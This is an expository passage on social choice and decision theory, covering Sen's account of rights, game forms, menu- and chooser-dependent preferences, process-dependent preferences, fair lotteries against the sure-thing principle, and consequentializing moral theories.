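Sen represented a right as power over a pair of states. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that, on this view, if a person has the right to decide between x and y and prefers x, society must not choose y from any set of possible states that contains x. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue in *Individual Rights Revisited* that this representation often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right.

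Their counterexample concerns two men who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Write (white, blue) for the state in which the first man wears white and the second wears blue. The first man would like them to match, and the second would like them to differ:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | (white, white) | (blue, blue) | (white, blue) | (blue, white) |
| Second man | (white, blue) | (blue, white) | (white, white) | (blue, blue) |

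They dress at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. Suppose both are cautious and pick the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. For each of them, white risks his third choice and blue risks his worst, so both wear white. The second man would have preferred (white, blue), which differs only in the colour of his own shirt. By Sen's condition, his right to choose between those two states has been violated, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

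If both men are optimists instead, and each chooses the shirt that could lead to his best result, the first wears white and the second wears blue. The result changes even though their preferences haven't. So Pattanaik and Xu doubt that any rule that derives a social choice directly from preferences can represent this kind of right. Sen's condition does fit the case if (white, white) and (white, blue) are the only possible states and the second man knows it, since he will then pick the one he prefers. The problem arises when his power over that pair is extended to every larger set.

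Gaertner and colleagues represent rights by a game form instead. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the state that results from each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. The right to choose between two shirts is then permission to wear either one, together with a ban on certain kinds of interference by others. A person can choose unwisely or be unlucky without anyone having violated the right.

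*On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) illustrates the idea with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. Under one game form, the smoker may smoke without asking, and the non-smoker may leave. Under another, the smoker needs the non-smoker's permission. Suppose the smoker most wants to smoke alone, and the non-smoker most wants clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. Under the first game form, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the smoker doesn't smoke and both stay. When the train company chooses a game form, it decides who has which right.

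Sen answered that outcomes still matter when deciding which actions to permit. It is hard to see how the train company could decide whether to permit smoking without considering what smoke does to other passengers. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'," he wrote in 1992, as quoted by Suzumura and Yoshihara. In his Nobel lecture, Sen conceded that his critics were right to reject his original account as insufficient, but warned against considering only process.

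Game forms don't remove the Paretian liberal problem, as Suzumura and Yoshihara acknowledge. To see why, give the prude and the lewd reader a copy of the book each, and let both decide for themselves:

| | Lewd reader reads | Lewd reader doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, lewd reader's 1st | Prude's 2nd choice, lewd reader's 2nd |
| **Prude doesn't read** | Prude's 3rd choice, lewd reader's 3rd | Prude's 1st choice, lewd reader's 4th |

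The prude prefers not to read and the lewd reader prefers to read, no matter what the other does. Both end up with their third choice, although both could have had their second. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best action leads to a worse result for both. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can also return when each person describes the states in his own way.

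Sen would ask what priority people themselves give to liberty and to unanimity, rather than have either always take priority. The lewd reader may want the prude to read the book and still think that the prude's reading is none of his business. Society could then disregard his preference for a over b because he wants it to, whereas Dworkin would disregard it whether or not the lewd reader agreed.

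The game-form account has another weakness, which matters for preferences about how people are treated. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of her religion. Pattanaik and Xu note that a list of permitted actions can't express this rule, because a forbidden dismissal and a permitted one are the same action with different motives. They think the problem affects nearly every right to do something without punishment, such as the right to criticise the government.

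### Outcomes paired with the options they came from

Arrow suggested that a social state could include the process by which society makes its choice. A person might prefer a distribution of goods reached through a free market to the same distribution reached through government rationing. *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) develops this idea by letting people rank social states paired with the decision procedures that led to them. The non-smoker can then prefer clean air that he had a right to over clean air that he got only because the smoker was in a good mood.

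*Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism* (Suzumura and Xu, 2006) uses a different pair, (x, A), meaning that outcome x was chosen from the set of options A. Unlike Kreps's formula for menus, this can represent a person who values having a choice for its own sake. For example, a diner who always orders steak can prefer steak from a full menu to steak from a menu with nothing else on it. The pair also distinguishes a person who is fasting from one who is starving, since both go hungry but only the first could have eaten.

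Suzumura and Xu define four types of people, and measure the range of options by counting them:

- **Extreme consequentialists** care only about the outcome, so they are always indifferent between (x, A) and (x, B).
- **Strong consequentialists** compare outcomes first. If x and y would be equally good with no alternatives, they prefer the one from the larger set.
- **Extreme non-consequentialists** care only about the number of options.
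- **Strong non-consequentialists** compare the number of options first, and use the outcomes to break ties.

Three comparisons are enough to tell them apart, if all but the extreme non-consequentialist like steak better than fish:

| | Steak from 1 option or steak from 3? | Steak from 1 option or fish from 3? | Steak from 3 options or fish from the same 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialist | Indifferent | Steak | Steak |
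| Strong consequentialist | Steak from 3 | Steak | Steak |
| Extreme non-consequentialist | Steak from 3 | Fish | Indifferent |
| Strong non-consequentialist | Steak from 3 | Fish | Steak |

Most people probably fall somewhere in between, and the framework allows for trade-offs. For example, someone might value steak at 10, fish at 6 and each option on the menu at 1. She would then prefer fish from a menu of seven (6 + 7 = 13) to steak from a menu of two (10 + 2 = 12).

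Counting options is a crude measure of freedom, because a second brand of the same mineral water adds as much to the count as the first vegetarian dish. Suzumura and Xu acknowledge this problem, and also cite Gerald Dworkin's argument that more options can be a burden.

### Does the richer object rescue social choice?

Arrow's original theory in effect treats everyone as an extreme consequentialist, someone who cares only about outcomes. Suzumura and Xu instead have people rank pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the set of options it was chosen from. They show that Arrow's impossibility remains if everyone is still an extreme consequentialist, but that a rule can satisfy versions of his conditions if people differ in this respect.

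Suppose that Eva is always an extreme consequentialist and Sam is always a strong one. Society follows Sam whenever he strictly prefers one outcome to the other, and follows Eva whenever he finds the outcomes equally good. Sam is not a dictator, because he prefers the same dinner from a longer menu while Eva, and therefore society, is indifferent. The rule also satisfies the Pareto principle and two weakened forms of independence. The full independence condition requires society's ranking of two pairs to depend only on how individuals rank those two pairs. Iwata proved that no rule for such a society can satisfy both this condition and the strong form of the Pareto principle, which also requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is.

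Suzumura and Xu (2004) proved in *Welfarist-consequentialism, similarity of attitudes, and Arrow's general impossibility theorem* that a single strong non-consequentialist provides another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, with full independence. Under their rule, society ranks any outcome from a larger set of options above any outcome from a smaller one. When the sets are the same size, society follows the first person's preference if they have one option, the second person's if they have two, and so on. The non-consequentialist always prefers the larger set, so society never overrides a unanimous preference.

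Neither rule offers a fairer way to make decisions. A society normally has to choose from one given set S, so it compares only pairs that share S, such as (x, S) and (y, S), and ranking those pairs is the same as ranking the outcomes. Arrow's theorem therefore applies again whenever S has three or more members. Under the first rule, Sam gets his way whenever he strictly prefers one member of S to another. Under the second, one person still gets their way like this, but the size of S determines who it is. Ranking pairs avoids a dictator only across different sets of options.

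A person who cares about options may still be judging by outcomes. Sen's capability approach assesses people's lives partly by what they are free to do and be. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, reports that Suzumura called the approach consequentialist in 2000 but later said that it had a non-consequentialist basis. Qizilbash explains that the right label depends on whether "outcome" means the final result alone or Sen's comprehensive outcome.

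## How can a preference depend on the way an outcome came about?

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) begins with a guest at a garden party who can tell which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if a bossy host made him sit in it, but if he has to choose for himself, he leaves it for someone else and takes a plainer chair. In Sen's other example, someone who prefers mangoes to apples may refuse to take the last mango from a fruit basket, but still be very pleased if another guest forces it on him.

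An economist who recorded only who sat where would find the guest in the comfortable chair at some parties and in a plain one at others, for no visible reason. Sen calls the final result alone, such as who ends up in which chair, the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how people reached that result, in particular who chose and what they could have chosen instead. The guest has a perfectly orderly ranking of comprehensive outcomes:

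1. He sits in the comfortable chair because the host insisted.
2. He sits in a plain chair that he chose himself.
3. He sits in the comfortable chair because he grabbed it.

If the host lets him choose, only the last two are available, and he takes the better one. Sen therefore regards him as a maximiser, someone who picks the option he ranks highest.

To write this down, let a person's ranking vary with the chooser j and with the menu S. Then x ≻(j, S) y means that she prefers x to y when j chooses from S. Her preferences can vary in two ways:

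- **Chooser dependence:** x ≻(j, S) y but y ≻(k, S) x, for some options x and y, some menu S and two different choosers j and k.
- **Menu dependence:** x ≻(j, S) y but y ≻(j, T) x, for some options x and y, some chooser j and two different menus S and T.

The guest's preference about chairs is chooser-dependent, because it flips when the host makes the choice. His preference about mangoes is chooser-dependent too, since he is happy to have the last mango if someone else decides he should. It is also menu-dependent, because he would help himself to a mango if there were two.

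### Four reasons to leave the last mango

Sen gives four possible explanations for such choices. The guest may care about his reputation, since people who know him as considerate may treat him better later. He may think it morally wrong to help himself at other people's expense. The way he chooses may affect his welfare directly, for example because he hates the looks he gets when he dashes for the best chair. Or he may follow a convention about proper behaviour without thinking about morality or his own gain.

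These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the guest is alone with the basket and nobody will ever know who took the mango. If he was protecting his reputation or avoiding stares, he will now take it. If he thinks taking it would be unfair to later guests, he will leave it. If he follows the convention out of habit, he will probably leave it too, but if he moves to a country where good manners require guests to empty the basket, he will start taking the last mango once he has learned the custom.

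Only the guest's concern for his reputation is plainly instrumental, because it depends on what will happen to him later. The unpleasant looks affect his welfare at the time. Sen points out that even if the guest is purely selfish, his utility function has to cover how he chooses as well as what he gets. A list of the goods he ends up with, as in standard consumer theory, would leave out the looks.

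Sen also describes the behaviour with a rule instead of a ranking. The guest first rules out whatever it would be rude to take, then picks the fruit he likes best from the rest. A menu-dependent ranking that puts the rude options last predicts the same choices, so we can't tell which account is right by watching him choose. The accounts differ over whether he prefers the apple in the circumstances or still wants the mango and goes without it.

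### How the mango breaks the weak axiom

Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Samuelson, to test whether choices could come from a fixed ranking. Suppose someone picks exactly one option from each set she is offered. Under the axiom, if she ever picks x when y is available, she must never pick y when x is available.

Let the small basket S contain one mango and two apples, and let the large basket T contain the same three fruits and a second mango. (S needs two apples, because otherwise the guest would be taking the last apple.)

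1. From S, the guest picks an apple, although he could have had the first mango. By the weak axiom, he must never pick that mango when he could have that apple.
2. From T, he picks the first mango, although he could have had the same apple.
3. The two choices together therefore violate the axiom.

Allowing the guest an intransitive ranking doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, cite a theorem Marcel Richter proved in 1971, which gives the exact condition under which some relation, even one with cycles, can account for a person's choices. If x is on a menu and, for each option on that menu, the person has on some occasion chosen x when that option was available, then x must be among the options the person would choose from this menu. The guest chose the first mango from T, where both apples were available, so the condition requires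 him to be willing to choose it from S. He isn't, so no relation between the fruits can explain his behaviour.

A ranking of comprehensive outcomes can explain his choices. He likes a mango best if another is left for the next person, then an apple if another apple is left, and the last mango least. The small basket has only one mango, so he can't have his favourite and takes an apple. One could object that if options can be relabelled like this, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

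### Why Sen says this is not a framing effect

Psychologists have found many cases in which people reverse their choices when only the wording changes. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When people were told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they were told that 400 people would die, which is the same result, 22% did.

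Sen argues that the mango case is different because framing presents the same decision in different ways, whereas changing the basket changes the decision itself. The next person can still have a mango if the guest takes one from the large basket, but not if he takes one from the small basket. The guest can point to this difference when asked to explain his choice, while a participant in the disease experiment has no comparable difference to point to.

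Dietrich and List turn this contrast into a general model in which people see each option as a bundle of properties, notice only some of them, and choose the option whose noticed properties they like best. Context can then matter in two ways. It can change which properties a person notices, as when an advertisement makes a shopper think about calories. Dietrich and List suggest that many framing effects work like this. The person may also care about a property that involves the context. Their example, taken from Sen, is a dinner guest who never takes the largest piece of cake and so always ends up with the second largest. The guest attends to size and politeness at every dinner, but whether a slice is polite to take depends on the other slices.

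The distinction doesn't perfectly separate good reasoning from bad, and Dietrich and List don't say that it does. One of their examples of a crude shortcut is a shopper who always buys a banana larger than the average of the batch. "Larger than average" involves the context just as "polite" does. To defend the cake guest but not the banana shopper, we need to explain why politeness is worth caring about, which we can't learn from the structure of their choices.

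### When the menu is a clue

In another of Sen's examples of menu dependence, the preference depends on the menu for a different reason. A man you barely know invites you to tea, and you accept. If he had offered you a choice of tea, heroin or cocaine, you would have gone home. *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism* (Suzumura and Xu, 2000) quotes this case as one in which the extra options have "epistemic value", because you learn from them what kind of person he is.

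The visitor's choice is like that of the restaurant diner who switched to steak when he learned that the kitchen served snails. In both cases, a new option changes what the person believes about an old one. If the visitor had already known about the drugs, the longer list would not have changed his choice. The guest at the fruit basket, by contrast, chooses differently when there is a second mango, even though he learns nothing about the fruit from it.

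Both cases conflict with an axiom in Suzumura and Xu's theory, which ranks pairs (x, A) of an outcome and an option set. Under this axiom, called independence, adding the same new option to A and B cannot change how someone ranks (x, A) against (y, B). Suppose A and B are both the small basket, x is an apple and y is the first mango. The guest ranks the apple higher, but after the second mango is added to both sets, he ranks the first mango higher.

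All four types defined earlier, from the extreme consequentialist to the strong non-consequentialist, satisfy this axiom, so the polite guest is none of them. He can still rank the pairs: the first mango from the large basket, then an apple from either basket, then the first mango from the small one. He doesn't fit the four types because they value a menu only for how many options it has, whereas he cares about what his choice leaves for others.

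### Menu dependence in groups

Menu dependence matters for groups as well as individuals. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow's theorem has an unstated assumption that society uses a single ranking whatever the menu, so that removing an option never changes how the remaining ones compare. They use Sen's fruit basket example, with apples, to argue that a fair choice for a group may also depend on what else is possible.

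They propose a rule that starts from how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as measured by her preferences over lotteries. For each person, the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the others fall in between. Society then ranks the options by their totals. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. Two of them slightly prefer pizza to curry, and the third much prefers curry. If those are the only options, pizza wins by 2 points to 1. But if there is also a sushi bar, which the first two can't stand, the scores change:

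| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second friend | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third friend | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **2** | **2.8** | **0.5** |

Curry now beats pizza, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Comparison with the sushi bar shows how little the first two friends would lose by eating curry. This menu dependence differs from the mango guest's because the friends don't care how they came to choose the restaurant. A weakness of the rule is that whoever draws up the list can change the winner by adding an option that nobody will pick.

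### Pairing a result with a process

Sen's notation includes the chooser and the menu, but people care about other features of a process too, such as whether somebody lied. Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) offers a more general framework, in which people rank pairs (x, p), where x is a result and p is the process that led to it. Two definitions describe how the process can matter:

- **Process-indifference:** (x, p) ~ (x, q) for every result x and all processes p and q. The person doesn't care how a result came about.
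- **Process-separability:** for all results x and y and all processes p and q, (x, p) ≽ (y, p) exactly when (x, q) ≽ (y, q). The person puts the results in the same order whatever the process.

Anyone who is process-indifferent also has process-separable preferences. If she ranks x at least as high as y under process p, and changing the process makes no difference to her, she must rank them the same way under another process q. But someone can have process-separable preferences without being process-indifferent. Maria prefers a refund to no refund whether her agent is honest or lies, so her preferences are separable, but she isn't process-indifferent because she would rather the agent got the refund honestly.

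Dietrich and List describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and the president followed the proper procedures before the vote, and against it if they didn't, although the reform and its consequences would be the same. His preferences are not separable, because whether he prefers the reform to pass or fail depends on whether they followed the procedures.

Whether preferences are separable depends on what we count as the process. If the process is "choosing from this basket", the mango guest's preferences are not separable, because he ranks an apple above a mango in one basket and below it in the other. But if the process is either "taking the last one of its kind" or "leaving at least one for others", his preferences could be separable. He might prefer a mango to an apple in both cases, and simply dislike taking the last of anything.

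### The runner who could cheat

Sandbu illustrates the framework with a runner who can win or lose a race, and can do either fairly or by cheating. She would rather win than lose, and rather run fairly than cheat, but these two wishes leave open how she ranks a win by cheating against a fair loss:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping ranking | Fair win | Win by cheating | Fair loss | Loss despite cheating |
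| Juxtaposed ranking | Fair win | Fair loss | Win by cheating | Loss despite cheating |

In the juxtaposed ranking, both fair results come before both dishonest ones. In the overlapping ranking, fair and dishonest results are intermixed. Neither ranking is process-indifferent, but both are separable, because in each, winning ranks above losing whether she runs fairly or cheats.

If we describe her options in full, either ranking satisfies the weak axiom, as any complete and transitive ranking of pairs would. The difference appears when an observer sees only the results. For example, she might run one race in which she is the fastest and can win fairly if she tries, and another in which a faster rival will beat her unless she cheats.

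| | First race: fair win or fair loss | Second race: win by cheating or fair loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping ranking | Wins | Wins |
| Juxtaposed ranking | Wins | Loses |

In both races, the observer sees a choice between winning and losing. A runner with the overlapping ranking always chooses to win. A runner with the juxtaposed ranking chooses to win in one race and lose in the other, which violates the weak axiom as applied to results. Separability doesn't prevent this violation because it covers only comparisons between results of the same process, and in the second race, winning and losing come from different processes.

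Sandbu's key condition, Weak Inter-Process Consistency, requires that for any two different results x and y, if (x, p) ≽ (y, q) holds for one choice of the processes p and q, then it holds for every choice. The juxtaposed ranking violates this condition. It places a fair loss above a win by cheating, so the condition would require a loss to rank at least as high as a win whatever the processes, but the ranking also places a fair win above a fair loss.

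Because of the word "different", the condition still allows a person to prefer a fair win to a dishonest one. Without that word, the condition would be the same as process-indifference. Every pair is at least as good as itself, so (x, p) ≽ (x, p), and the condition would then let us swap in other processes, which would make (x, p) and (x, q) equally good.

But it doesn't allow much more than that. Suppose the results are sums of money, and Maria prefers 201 euros to 200 when both come from honest requests. Weak Inter-Process Consistency then requires her to prefer 201 euros from a lie to 200 euros from an honest request. Her feelings about lying, however strong, can affect her choice only when the sums are equal. Most people who care about honesty would probably give up a euro to avoid lying, and anyone who looked only at the sums would find their choices inconsistent.

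Risk makes the condition even harder to satisfy. Maria's ranking in the earlier refund calculation overlapped, because she preferred even a dishonest refund to an honest failure. Given a choice between a certain refund and a certain failure, she would always choose the refund, just as the runner with the overlapping ranking always chooses to win. Yet she preferred an honest request with a 0.6 chance of success to a lie with a 0.9 chance. If both methods were honest, she would prefer the 0.9 chance. Someone who sees only her chances of a refund would see her sometimes prefer the better chance and sometimes the worse one.

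### When should a person ignore the process?

The runner with the juxtaposed ranking and the professor both have complete and transitive rankings of pairs, so consistency alone gives them no reason to stop caring about the process. But in some cases almost everyone agrees that a person should ignore how she got to where she is. Sandbu uses the best-known case, sunk costs, to explain why.

A sunk cost is money or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. Suppose Nora has a theatre ticket for tonight, and there is a storm. If the ticket had been a present, she would stay at home, but she paid 50 euros for it, so she goes. Economics textbooks call this a mistake, the sunk cost fallacy, because the money is gone whether she goes or not.

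Written as pairs, Nora's preferences look just like the professor's:

| | If the process was proper, or the ticket was a present | If there was a breach, or she paid for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Reform above no reform | No reform above reform |
| Nora | Home above theatre | Theatre above home |

The professor and Nora both reverse their ranking of two results because of something that happened earlier, so both violate separability. Yet the professor seems principled, while Nora seems confused. The form of their preferences doesn't explain this difference, so the explanation must lie in what they value.

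Suppose Nora cares only about having a pleasant evening and about how much money she has left. However she got the ticket, the storm makes the theatre the less pleasant choice, and she will have the same amount of money tomorrow whether or not she goes. If she bases her choice on the ticket's price, she gets a worse evening by her own standards. Rationality then requires her to ignore the process, because she has no reason to value it. The professor does have a reason, because he thinks that officials should follow procedures and his vote is a way of holding them to that.

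If a company has spent 9 million euros on a product that needs another 2 million and will bring in only 1 million, directors who want profit should stop, because finishing would lose a further million. Suppose instead that a family is finishing a wooden boat that their late mother began, although they could buy a better one for less. They want her boat finished, and buying another would not achieve that, so they have a reason to continue even though an accountant might call their past work a sunk cost.

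Anyone accused of irrationality could appeal to a preference of this kind. Nora could say that she travels through the storm on principle, because she values not wasting money. Sometimes that will be true. To check, we can remind her that the 50 euros are gone whatever she does, and see whether she still wants to go. If she then decides to stay home, she had made a mistake about the results and wasn't acting on a principle about the process. If she still goes, and would say the same about other tickets on other nights, it is harder to show that she is wrong. One could still argue that avoiding this kind of waste isn't worth caring about, but that is a claim about what is valuable, which the axioms of choice don't settle.

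### Why voting in a rigged election is worthless

A procedure could matter because of the results it leads to, or for its own sake. Sandbu describes a third possibility, in which a procedure's value depends on its connection to results even though it isn't a means to them.

His example is voting. Suppose that Nora votes in a fair national election and her candidate wins easily. One vote among millions almost never decides who wins, and she knew from the polls that her candidate was safe, but she still values having taken part. She would also rather have this president elected than have the army install the same person. Her preference passes the test for being non-instrumental because it remains when the winner is the same either way.

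Now suppose that officials had chosen the winner in advance and would have announced the same name however people voted. Nora casts her ballot exactly as before, and the same candidate takes office. Most people would say her vote was now worthless. If she had valued voting purely for itself, as someone might enjoy singing whether or not anybody is listening, it would have kept its value.

| How a person values a procedure | Does it still matter if the result is the same without it? | Does it still matter if it has no influence on the result? |
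|---|---|---|
| As a means, like taking a bus to work | No | No |
| For itself, like singing | Yes | Yes |
| As Nora values voting | Yes | No |

Voting would be just as pointless if the officials openly admitted that they would ignore the ballots, so deception doesn't explain what Nora minds. An election that her candidate is certain to win still seems worth voting in, as long as the votes determine the winner, so the tiny chance that her vote will decide the result doesn't explain her preference either.

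With three voters and two candidates, A and B, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of ballots. Under majority rule, A wins in four and B in the other four. In the rigged election, A wins in all eight. If two people vote for A and one for B, A wins under both systems, which then differ only in what would have happened if people had voted differently.

A full record of what everyone did on election day could therefore leave out what Nora cares about, because the queue, the ballots and the announcement might be identical in the two elections. To represent her preference, the process p in the pair (x, p) has to include the rule that connects ballots to winners, and therefore who would have won if people had voted differently. Being heard before a decision can have the same kind of value. An employee may want her manager to listen to her side before deciding whether to dismiss her, even if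 she expects to lose her job anyway. If the manager has already signed the dismissal letter, she doesn't get what she wanted, even if the conversation is word for word the same.

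## Can every concern about means be restated as a concern about outcomes?

Dr Chang has one dose of medicine and two sick children who need it. The dose has a 91% chance of curing the first child and a 90% chance of curing the second. In this example from *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen supposes that Dr Chang would rather draw lots than choose between the children himself. Drawing lots with even odds lowers the chance of a cure from 91% to 90.5%, but it gives both children a chance of receiving the dose.

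Expected utility theory has no room for this preference if an outcome records only which child gets the dose. The expected utility of drawing lots is then the average of two numbers, and an average can't be higher than both of them. The preference also violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose that Dr Chang draws lots by tossing a coin:

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first child | First child | First child |
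| Toss, with heads for the first child | First child | Second child |
| Toss, with heads for the second child | Second child | First child |
| Choose the second child | Second child | Second child |

He prefers the toss in the second row to choosing the first child. Both acts give the dose to the first child on heads, so by the sure-thing principle we may change that shared result to "second child" without affecting his preference. The toss then becomes the act in the bottom row, and choosing the first child becomes the toss in the third row. So he should prefer choosing the second child to the toss. But he prefers the toss, because it is just as fair whichever child gets the dose on heads.

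Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 against Harsanyi, who had applied the axioms of expected utility to society's choices. In Mark Machina's 1989 version, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than decide. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, but she replies that he has had his chance.

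### Fairness as part of the prize

The standard defence of the axioms is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "the first child gets the dose by fair lot" and "the first child gets the dose because the doctor chose her" count as different outcomes. Suppose Dr Chang counts one point for each percentage point of the chance of a cure and five more for a fair lot. Choosing the first child is then worth 91, and the toss is worth ½(91 + 5) + ½(90 + 5) = 95.5. The two acts no longer have the same outcome if the coin lands heads, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply to them. The mother can also tell Benjamin that if Abigail gets the treat now, she gets it by fair lot, so a second toss would add nothing.

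In Savage's theory, this solution brings back the problem of impossible acts, because Dr Chang must also rank an act in which the first child wins a fair lottery whichever way the coin lands. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require him to rank such acts.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory*, object that defending an axiom by redescribing outcomes is often trivial. If the axiom no longer applies to a case, the case can't refute it, but the axiom also has no implications for the case. They ask defenders to develop each redescription into a proper theory, and try this themselves for the Allais choices, where the usual redescription adds regret or disappointment to winning nothing. Using existing theories of those emotions, they find that one can keep the expected utility axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The philosopher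 Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function.

Requiring Dr Chang's five-point bonus for fairness to be the same for any two children makes this account of his values testable. He should then draw lots only when their chances of a cure differ by less than ten percentage points. If the chances are 91% and 60%, the toss is worth 80.5 and treating the first child is worth 91, so he should treat the first child. If he still tosses the coin, the account is wrong. If the bonus could differ for every pair of children, no choice he made could count against the account.

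### Turning a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes

Philosophers have applied redescription to whole moral theories, which they call consequentializing. The aim is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as a theory about duties, rights or virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* sets out a general recipe:

1. Let the outcome of an act be everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself.
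2. Rank the outcome of each act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids.
3. If the original theory treats some acts as morally better than others, put their outcomes in the same order.
4. Permit an act exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

On one view, lying is wrong because God forbids it. Restated in terms of outcomes, the view is that lying is wrong because an outcome in which the agent lies ranks below one in which she keeps all the commandments. The same lies are wrong on both versions. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore hold that every plausible moral theory can be restated in this way.

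Portmore wants to restate concerns about means as concerns about outcomes because utilitarianism combines an attractive idea with repellent verdicts. The idea, which seems hard to deny, is that people may always do what turns out best. But if only the total of pleasure and pain matters, one may kill an innocent person for a slightly higher total. Sachs (2008) explains in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* that Portmore hopes to keep this idea without accepting those verdicts.

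### Why Abe needs a ranking of his own

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his word. Counting a broken promise as bad in itself doesn't capture this judgment, because two broken promises would then be worse than one, which would mean Abe should break his.

The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on who is acting. Give each broken promise a value of −1 from a bystander's point of view, and let Abe count his own as −3:

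| | Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander's ranking | −2 | −1 |
| Abe's ranking | −2 | −3 |

The bystander has reason to hope that Abe breaks his promise, and Abe has reason to keep it. Dreier makes this difference seem less odd by pointing out that I may fittingly prefer my children's safety to your children's, while you prefer the reverse. Consequentializers add that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises but not for Bert's. A few philosophers, including Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya, have tried to reach the same verdict without rankings that vary from person to person.

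With these numbers, Abe should still break his promise if doing so would save four others. If he may not break it however many others that would save, no finite value for breaking it is low enough. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, notes that an absolute ban on lying would require each person to give her own lies infinite disvalue. If she also may not lie now to avoid telling several lies next year, her ranking has to change over time, since all of those lies are hers. He thinks a critic could reasonably find such values hard to believe, given how similar the lies are.

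Permissions need a further adjustment. You may take your last aspirin for a severe headache, but you may also give it to a stranger with a mild one. Theodore Sider's theory allows both by using two rankings, one by what is best overall and one by what is best for everyone else. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose, though, that two tablets would relieve either your pain or the equal pain of two strangers, who need only one each. Giving them away ranks higher on both, so keeping them is wrong under Sider's theory. A later variant multiplies your own welfare by ten in the overall ranking, which makes it permissible to keep the tablets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the factor of ten arbitrary.

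### If we can redescribe anything, do the axioms forbid anything?

John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. As described, these preferences violate transitivity. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home instead of visiting Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different alternatives, depending on what he turned down, and his ranking is transitive. From best to worst, it is: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

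Maurice's excuse is reasonable, but the method works without one, as it did for Jack's cycle earlier. If we label every alternative with the one it competes against, each labelled alternative appears in only one choice. The choices then never form a chain, so they can't violate transitivity, which only restricts chains.

Broome proposes two ways to stop this. The first is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but to require a rational person to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about them justifies a preference. If fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, Maurice must be indifferent between his two ways of staying at home, and his preferences form a cycle again. Dr Chang's preference is easier to defend under either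 proposal, because fairness is a good reason to care how a child came to get the medicine. A doctor who cared whether the coin was minted in an even year would not have a good reason.

Both proposals mean that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this to argue against followers of David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Extreme Humeans accept any preferences, while moderate Humeans accept any single preference but require preferences to fit together, for example by being transitive. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable because, without a rule about which differences matter, transitivity doesn't restrict the choices people actually face, and such a rule makes some particular preferences irrational.

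Dreier replied in 1996 with a test that doesn't require a list of good reasons. He would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with turning down Rome to stay at home, a choice Maurice can think about but never face. If Maurice prefers staying at home, he cares about the context and his choices make sense, but they don't if he had just never noticed the cycle in his preferences.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) uses an invented character, Mauricette, to show that Dreier's test can fail. She makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable as his, yet she would take the mountains over an evening at home whatever the alternative had been. The context changes how much she enjoys Rome, which Dreier's question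 doesn't cover. Dreier could ask about every alternative in every context, but few people could answer so many questions about impossible choices.

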